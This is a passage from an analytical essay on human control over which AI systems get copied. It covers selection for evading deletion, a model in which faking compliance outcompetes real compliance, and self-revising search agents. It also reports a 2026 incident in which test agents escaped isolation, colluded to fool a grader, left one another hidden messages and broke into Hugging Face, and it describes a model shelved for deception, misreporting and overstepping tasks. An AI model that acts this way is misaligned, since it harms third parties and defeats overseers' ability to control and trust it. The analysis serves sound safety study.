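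He is right that people make the decisions in these cases, so the sixth premise holds. But the argument is supposed to show that people control the outcome, and "people" can mean one group in the premise and another in the conclusion. Tobacco companies, not smokers or their families, controlled how addictive cigarettes were.

Selection can even affect what the choosers want. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the ingredient that causes the high. Boudry considers this a misleading description of a familiar problem of addiction. Growers controlled the strength, since they could have bred weaker plants if they had wanted to. It is less clear that users controlled it, if stronger cannabis changed how much of the drug they wanted. An AI system that alters its users' tastes while they choose between versions would raise the same doubt about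 whether they are in control.

### Outward tests and deception

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests cannot easily rule out rare catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. For example, an agent that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise, but many customers would pay more for one that works without asking.

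In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts the point about testing but thinks it proves little, because domestication normally relies on judging organisms from the outside. Breeders selected dogs by their looks and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics.

The comparison between dog breeders and model developers leaves out scale. A breeder who misses a rare fault in a dog has that one faulty dog and perhaps some faulty puppies, but a developer who misses one in a model may release the model to millions of people within days, with the fault in every copy.

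They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model that seems to deceive is continuing a story in the way its training text suggests, and that it has nothing to gain because whether it is copied does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Deception in the Darwinian sense would require deceptive systems to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations. He thinks selection works against deception, since companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Müller and colleagues answer that the origin of deception matters less than its effects, because a system that can deceive people and act in the world gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate.

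Boudry is probably right that most deceptive outputs today do not come from past competition between deceivers, but his claim that nothing depends on their success is too strong. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because users liked it, so a model's effect on its judges can determine whether it gets copied. Retraining also works only against deception that somebody detects, and OpenAI's researchers found that it can teach a model to hide its cheating instead.

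### Deleting systems that have escaped

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape control. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a drug kills nearly all the bacteria and the few that can survive it produce the next population.

People who choose which copies of an AI system to delete can very quickly, and unintentionally, breed copies that survive deletion. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and each sweep by defenders deletes 99% of the ordinary ones. At the start, one copy in 10,000 has a heritable change that lets it survive a sweep half the time. These evaders make up about 0.5% of the copies left after one sweep. If the population regrows after each sweep, they make up about 20% after two sweeps and 93% after three.

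If the defenders had acted when there were only 1,000 copies, the chance that no evader existed would, by the same calculation, have been about 90%, and a few quick sweeps would probably have removed every copy. Systems that copy themselves exactly would also be less of a problem, because evasion could not evolve without variation.

Boudry agrees that feral AI systems would be hard to eliminate and finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release some, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a disaster, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. Only a system that improved itself extremely fast could win before anyone responded, and he considers such rapid improvement very implausible.

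Some computer viruses alter their own code, but Boudry and Friederich class most viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate. Defenders have therefore had little practice against software that truly evolves, which makes the record of computer viruses less reassuring. Boudry also notes that early humans were an exception to his rule about hosts and prey, because they helped drive several large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI systems would face tougher opposition from domesticated ones.

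The central issue in July was how soon a move to the ecosystem scenario could happen. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and other research in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say they make such a move possible. Boudry argues that current systems remain domesticated because people set the benchmarks that determine which ones reproduce.

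Evolution in the wild requires more than copying. The copies would also need to find computing power repeatedly, avoid removal long enough to copy themselves again, and pass on differences that affect their success. The experiments make the premise less secure than it was when no AI system could copy itself, but they do not show that a population of copies could sustain itself.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about timing. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what people lose when they give up a technology, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. But he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

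### Penalties for systems that misbehave

People usually have less control over which AI systems are copied than a perfect breeder would, but more than they would in an open ecosystem. They restrict the systems they judge to be bad, and sometimes they judge wrongly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this situation as a contest between four heritable types of AI system.

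A self-directed system devotes all its resources to replication. A compliant one serves people, which costs it a fraction c of its growth. A display type is self-directed but spends a fraction c_D on looking compliant, and an escape type spends c_E on replicating through channels that people do not control. People cut the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed by a fraction π, the penalty, and they misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the types grow as follows:

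- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- display: 1 − c_D
- escape: 1 − c_E

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Display then grows at 0.85 and escape at 0.80 whatever the penalty, while the growth of the other two types depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Growth of self-directed type | Growth of compliant type | Fastest of all four |
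|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | Self-directed |
| 0.2 | 0.820 | 0.882 | Compliant |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.855 | Compliant |
| 0.6 | 0.460 | 0.846 | Display |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.810 | Display |

A weak penalty fails because misbehaviour still pays. A very strong one fails because of the evaluators' mistakes. Some compliant systems receive the penalty in error, and as it rises, being honest and occasionally punished becomes worse than paying a fixed price to look honest. Compliance grows fastest only when

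c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

which in the example means a penalty between about 0.123 and 0.556.

Better evaluation widens this range. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the upper limit disappears and any penalty above about 0.11 works. At an error rate of 30%, no penalty works, because the lower limit exceeds the upper one. If looking compliant is no harder than being compliant, no penalty helps, even when the evaluators make no other errors.

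The upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that display always fools the evaluators. If they caught just 5% of display systems in the example, compliance would grow fastest at every penalty above 0.123, including the maximum. In practice, people therefore need some chance of catching fakes more than they need to punish gently.

This part of the model also assumes that systems pass their type on unchanged, that nothing else affects their growth, and that they do not plan ahead or adapt to the penalty. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, but they point to behaviour that resembles display and escape. In one evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 agents directed many of their actions at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

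Even a penalty that works may have only a temporary effect. Once it ends, compliant and self-directed systems compete under whatever incentives remain. If people give compliant systems no special help, serving people still puts them at a disadvantage. With a disadvantage of 5% per AI generation (one cycle of training and release), the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls by half in about 14 generations and to about 8% of its starting value after 50. Lo and Zhao treat 50 AI generations as one human generation, which makes each AI generation about six months long.

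The decline can also be much slower. In three other examples, where people still favour helpful systems to some extent, at least 87% of AI activity is still aligned (of service to people) on average after one human generation. The aligned share typically takes 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run level. If people have removed every self-directed system, there is no decline until new ones arise.

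Alignment can last without penalties if AI systems depend on people and people choose which ones to help. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. If people restore only the systems that have served them, serving people works like insurance. If such failures occur in a fraction p of AI generations, the most successful line devotes a share p/c of its activity to serving people, up to 100%. With p at 2% and c at 5%, the share is 40%. The share is lower, and can fall to zero, if people help the wrong systems or the AI systems can restore themselves. People can therefore influence which systems spread without approving every copy, as long as the systems need something that people can withhold.

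### Letting the search choose

People can also voluntarily give up decisions about copying. They already leave most of the judging to other programs, as when a reward model scores responses during training. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rule for picking parents, but agents in newer systems can.

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an agent that searches for better programs and revises its own method of searching. It begins by favouring high-scoring programs as parents and keeping the best ones. After each batch of candidates, it reviews the results and may rewrite its methods for picking parents, changing programs, choosing extra tests and deciding which programs survive. The task, the official scoring function and the total number of candidates stay fixed.

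Ahmed and colleagues gave the agent 21 tasks, with up to 100 candidates for each. It revised itself on every task, typically for the first time after four candidates, and made a median of 11 revisions per run. It beat three other search systems on each of ten algorithm-design tasks, and its average score was 20.5% higher than the best rival's. It also had the best result on three of four tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, but it did worse than rivals on two of three mathematical tasks.

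Some of the agent's changes to selection were shrewd. In one task, only programs smaller than about 27 kilobytes led to large gains after a major redesign, but the rule of keeping the top scorers had been eliminating these small programs. The agent noticed this and protected the best one. In another task, a survival rule was backwards and kept the five weakest candidates. The agent corrected the rule and then revived a discarded program, from which the eventual winner descended.

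The researchers did not test what each revision contributed, and they list this as future work. The first revision came early, with most of the search still ahead, which makes it less impressive that at least 70% of the improvement on 14 tasks came after it.

People still set the objective in these experiments, although they left the choice of parents to the agent. A different scoring function would have changed what the search optimized for. The system always returned the candidate with the highest official score, even if the agent's own rule had discarded it, so a bad survival rule could waste effort but could not make the system return a worse program than one it had already found.

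They gave up influence over everything the score did not measure. A human breeder might prefer the more readable of two programs with equal scores. Here, the agent's rules determined which kinds of program left descendants, and people watching only the best score might not have known that those rules had changed. A preference for small programs is harmless, but a preference for programs with a hidden flaw could persist in the same way if the flaw did not lower the official score.

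This division of labour depends on a trustworthy score, which is available mainly for tasks that a machine can check. If another AI model supplies the score, people contribute only the instructions they give to that model. Müller and colleagues include "self-rewarding and self-deploying agents" among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. If an agent both scored its successors and put them into use, no person would decide which candidates were copied. People could still shut the whole process down, but they would not be choosing among candidates.

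### Keeping control of copying

As their main remedy, Müller and colleagues propose keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which they say must be "absolute and complete". They also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

Absolute control is already impossible for models whose weights anyone can download. Centralisation is also risky, because a mistake in a single authority's criteria would affect every system, whereas many breeders make different mistakes. A compromise would be to centralise only the permission to replicate and let many people choose the traits. That would preserve the variety that Boudry values and still make unauthorised copying easier to spot.

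Defenders may be able to control unauthorised copying without removing every copy. Suppose each copy would make three more if left alone, and defenders remove 70% of copies before they can make any. Each copy then produces 0.9 others on average, and an outbreak dies out after about ten copies in all. If defenders remove only 60%, each copy produces 1.2 others and the population can grow. Epidemiologists think about infections this way, and regulators can use the same reasoning to set a removal target below 100%. The margin can be small, so a change that helped slightly more copies avoid removal could turn a dying outbreak into a growing one.

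Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing five properties of a system and its surroundings:

- whether it can replicate or create new instances by itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
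- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging parts of itself;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity or evasion affect which versions last;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Before release, developers would have to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and give each variant a signature that its developer could revoke. The system would also have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

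Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but most are yes-or-no rules that don't define how much of each property is too much. Organon has persistent memory, variation and selection, and it creates its own worker agents. In the experiments, however, those workers could only edit their own program and had no access to the web, so counting these properties would make Organon look more dangerous than it was. Replication without permission, combined with access to computers where the copies could run, probably matters most.

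They also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, much as breeders keep pedigrees. The records would cover prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. If a model failed a shutdown test, its developer could use the records to find every system descended from it, including those that had passed the test.

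## Harm before judgement, and the cost of rejecting

The seventh premise of the argument for human control is that candidates do nothing that matters before people judge them, and that people never lose too much by rejecting them. Biomorphs meet both conditions. AI agents may not meet the first, because they can do real damage during training or testing, before anyone has decided whether to use them. Developers sometimes turn down finished models at some loss to themselves. But they lose much less by refusing one model than by stopping the search that produced it, and refusing a model does not undo harm it has already done.

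### Two dangers in a powerful search

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI from systems that never act. A tool, in his sense, calculates which action would score highest on some measure and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* quotes at length his example of Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

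The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently powerful search could be dangerous even in a tool. He considered software that searches for anything that meets a formal criterion of success. One danger is that the solution may meet the criterion in a way nobody intended. Layzell's radio circuits did this harmlessly, but a much more capable search might return a plan with disastrous effects that users failed to recognise. People would then carry out the plan themselves, so it would make little difference that the software had only described it.

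The other danger lies in how the search runs. A sophisticated search has to manage its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom worried that it might find a plan that began with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Suppose someone asks such a program to design a bridge. The first danger is that the design has a hidden flaw, and the second is that the program breaks into other people's computers to finish its calculations. The break-in would do harm even if the design was perfect, and rejecting the design afterward would not undo it.

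Bostrom thought the searches of 2014 were far too weak for this, because a program would need a model of the world about as rich as a human adult's. A reader in an online discussion of his argument added that an ordinary search program is also transparent, since someone can pause it halfway and predict its next steps, even if they cannot predict the result. This is a good defence of conventional software, but the reader accepted that it might not apply to neural networks.

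Developers can also reduce the first danger by changing what the program searches for. A program that searches for the most profitable plan may return one so alarming that nobody would follow it. If it instead searches for the words that would lead its user to make the most profit, a description that leaves out the alarming part can score higher. Searching for the plan itself is safer because the program does not score plans by whether people accept them, although users may still overlook a harmful detail.

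*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains that keeping AI systems as tools limits how much they can speed up work. If a person's checks take up half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. It also argues that acting makes a system better at finding answers, since it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. People therefore have reasons to let candidates act even before they have finished judging them.

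### Blueprints and agents

People can judge a blueprint before it does anything. An engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a girder will hold, and if it won't, nobody builds the bridge. People can also check a mathematical proof before relying on it, or read a short program before running it.

The parameters of a trained network are harmless while they sit on a disk. But researchers can predict only a little of a model's behaviour from its parameters, so they have to run the model to judge it. To test whether an agent can repair software, they have to give it software and the tools to change it. Testing whether it can break into computers requires giving it computers to attack, and often removing safeguards that would hide its full ability.

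More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they usually give an agent more ways to do harm. Ofria could measure his digital organisms in their main environment because it was only a program, but developers of AI agents often want to know how their agents behave in the real world.

Agents also act during training, long before anyone considers releasing them. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt many tasks without a person looking at the attempts.

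### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards disabled to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents reached the internet anyway on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for solutions to their test tasks.

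METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. Within four hours, the roughly 1,200 agents, in separate test environments, had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it.

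No one had accepted anything when the break-in happened. The research model responsible for most of the activity was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no release decision was pending. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Deleting both models that day might have prevented further harm but could not have prevented the break-in.

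The incident resembles Bostrom's second danger, because the harm came from how the agents searched for solutions and not from any solution they returned. It was much milder than his example. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers in addition to the automated graders. The company also considers the circumstances unusual. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks should therefore help, but developers cannot always tell in advance whether a task is impossible or only very hard.

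The outside investigation is valuable because it does not rely only on OpenAI's interpretation. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI.

### Whether better isolation restores the premise

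The natural reply is that OpenAI's isolation was faulty and that better isolation would make the premise true again. An agent that cannot affect the world outside its test is inert in the sense that matters, however active it is inside.

OpenAI has made or begun many changes along these lines. It is restricting its research computers to a short list of approved connections, running high-risk agents in separate virtual machines, and adding a second, independent layer of network controls. It has also expanded automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. Its researchers estimate that the current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but they already understood that incident, and a new kind of failure might be harder to detect.

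Isolation also limits what people can learn. Bostrom pointed out that a completely isolated system would be useless because it could not affect anything, and that even observing it lets information out. OpenAI's old environment allowed some connections because some research tasks needed them. Isolation can make harm much less likely, but developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for it.

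Changing the agents' instructions can help too. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. But some risk would remain. If each of 1,200 agents had a 5% chance of breaking out, 60 would break out on average. If that chance were a hundred times smaller and the agents acted independently, there would still be about a 45% chance that at least one would break out. One agent may be enough if it can share what it finds with the others.

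Another option is to judge models earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. The model still has to run during the evaluation, so some risk remains. Developers can reduce that risk by starting with tests that give the model few tools, and adding more only after it has behaved well. This works less well for faults that appear only when a model has more power.

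Better alarms would not have been enough in July. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July the company found a serious compromise of an internal service, took the service offline and began repairs. It resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

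OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so it depends on the company's willingness to accept these interruptions.

### When developers say no

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

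The decision had real drawbacks for OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. This is good evidence that a leading company can reject a capable model because of how it behaves.

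OpenAI's decision to scrap a model release over safety standards is weaker evidence that companies are always in a position to do so. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and having a strong product to fall back on makes it easier to reject a new one. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had also added two more GPT-6 models the week before and expected to release others soon. A company with an outdated product and little money would have found the same decision much harder.

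Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026. It had committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this commitment back in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can still pause, but whether it does now depends more on what other companies are doing.

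Competitors matter even to a company that cares about all the harm, not only its own losses. Suppose releasing a model would earn $1 billion, and a bad model would do $20 billion of damage. The company should reject the model if it is more than 5% likely to be bad. Now suppose a competitor is 80% likely to cause the same damage anyway. Rejecting a bad model then prevents only a fifth of the expected damage, or $4 billion, so the threshold rises to 25%.

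The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can apply it to the others. If each releases a risky model because it expects the rest to do so, they may all do something that none would have chosen alone. The example also leaves out that one company's refusal may persuade others to hold back. If companies agreed to slow down, those that kept to the agreement would lose less by refusing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, joined calls for slower development across the industry. This fits the view that companies find restraint easier when their competitors share it.

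### Rejecting a candidate and stopping the search

When a developer rejects a model, the search usually continues, because the staff, computers and training methods that produced it are still available for the next one. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Rejecting candidates does little to prevent harm they cause before anyone judges them. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm during training or testing. Over 20 models, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 33%, whether the developer releases all 20 or none. To lower that chance, the developer has to make training and testing safer or train fewer models.

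Stopping a search gives up more than rejecting a candidate does, because it loses every model the search might have produced, including good ones. Developers can instead stop only part of the search. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that, the week before it dropped the release, OpenAI had said it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. The halt reduced a source of harm that no decision about release could affect.

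A pause can also merely delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking abilities, but *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company still intended to release the model eventually. It began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks later. The delay may have given OpenAI time to add protections, which would make it worthwhile. But people have more control over a search if they will restart it only if certain conditions are met than if they have already decided to resume.

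### Rejected models with descendants

A model that developers refuse to release can still influence later models. The developers may use its parameters as the starting point for the next model, or train the next model on its outputs (distillation). Similarly, a kennel can protect its customers by refusing to sell an aggressive dog, but if it breeds from that dog, the puppies may inherit the aggression.

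Developers can have good reasons to build on a rejected model. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at some things, and the best agent in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents. But developers risk repairing only the faults they have found. If a rejected model has ten faults and the tests reveal seven, further training may remove those seven and the next model will pass the tests with the other three.

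Going back to an earlier model may avoid inherited faults, but it loses the later improvements. The faults may also return if the same training is repeated, so developers have to find and change whatever in the training encouraged them.

The events before the Hugging Face break-in show how behaviour can outlast the conditions in which it developed. In early July, OpenAI's repairs removed the service that agents had been using to leave one another messages. On 8 July, agents running the research model found a new way to leave them. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board existed, and later found that training had reinforced improvised communication of this kind. The company thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board, but it cannot check this by rerunning events without that training.

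OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation. This is sensible because it separates the decision to release a model from the decision to let it shape its successors. The second may need the stricter test, because a company can withdraw a released model when it discovers a fault, but by then the fault may already have passed to other models.
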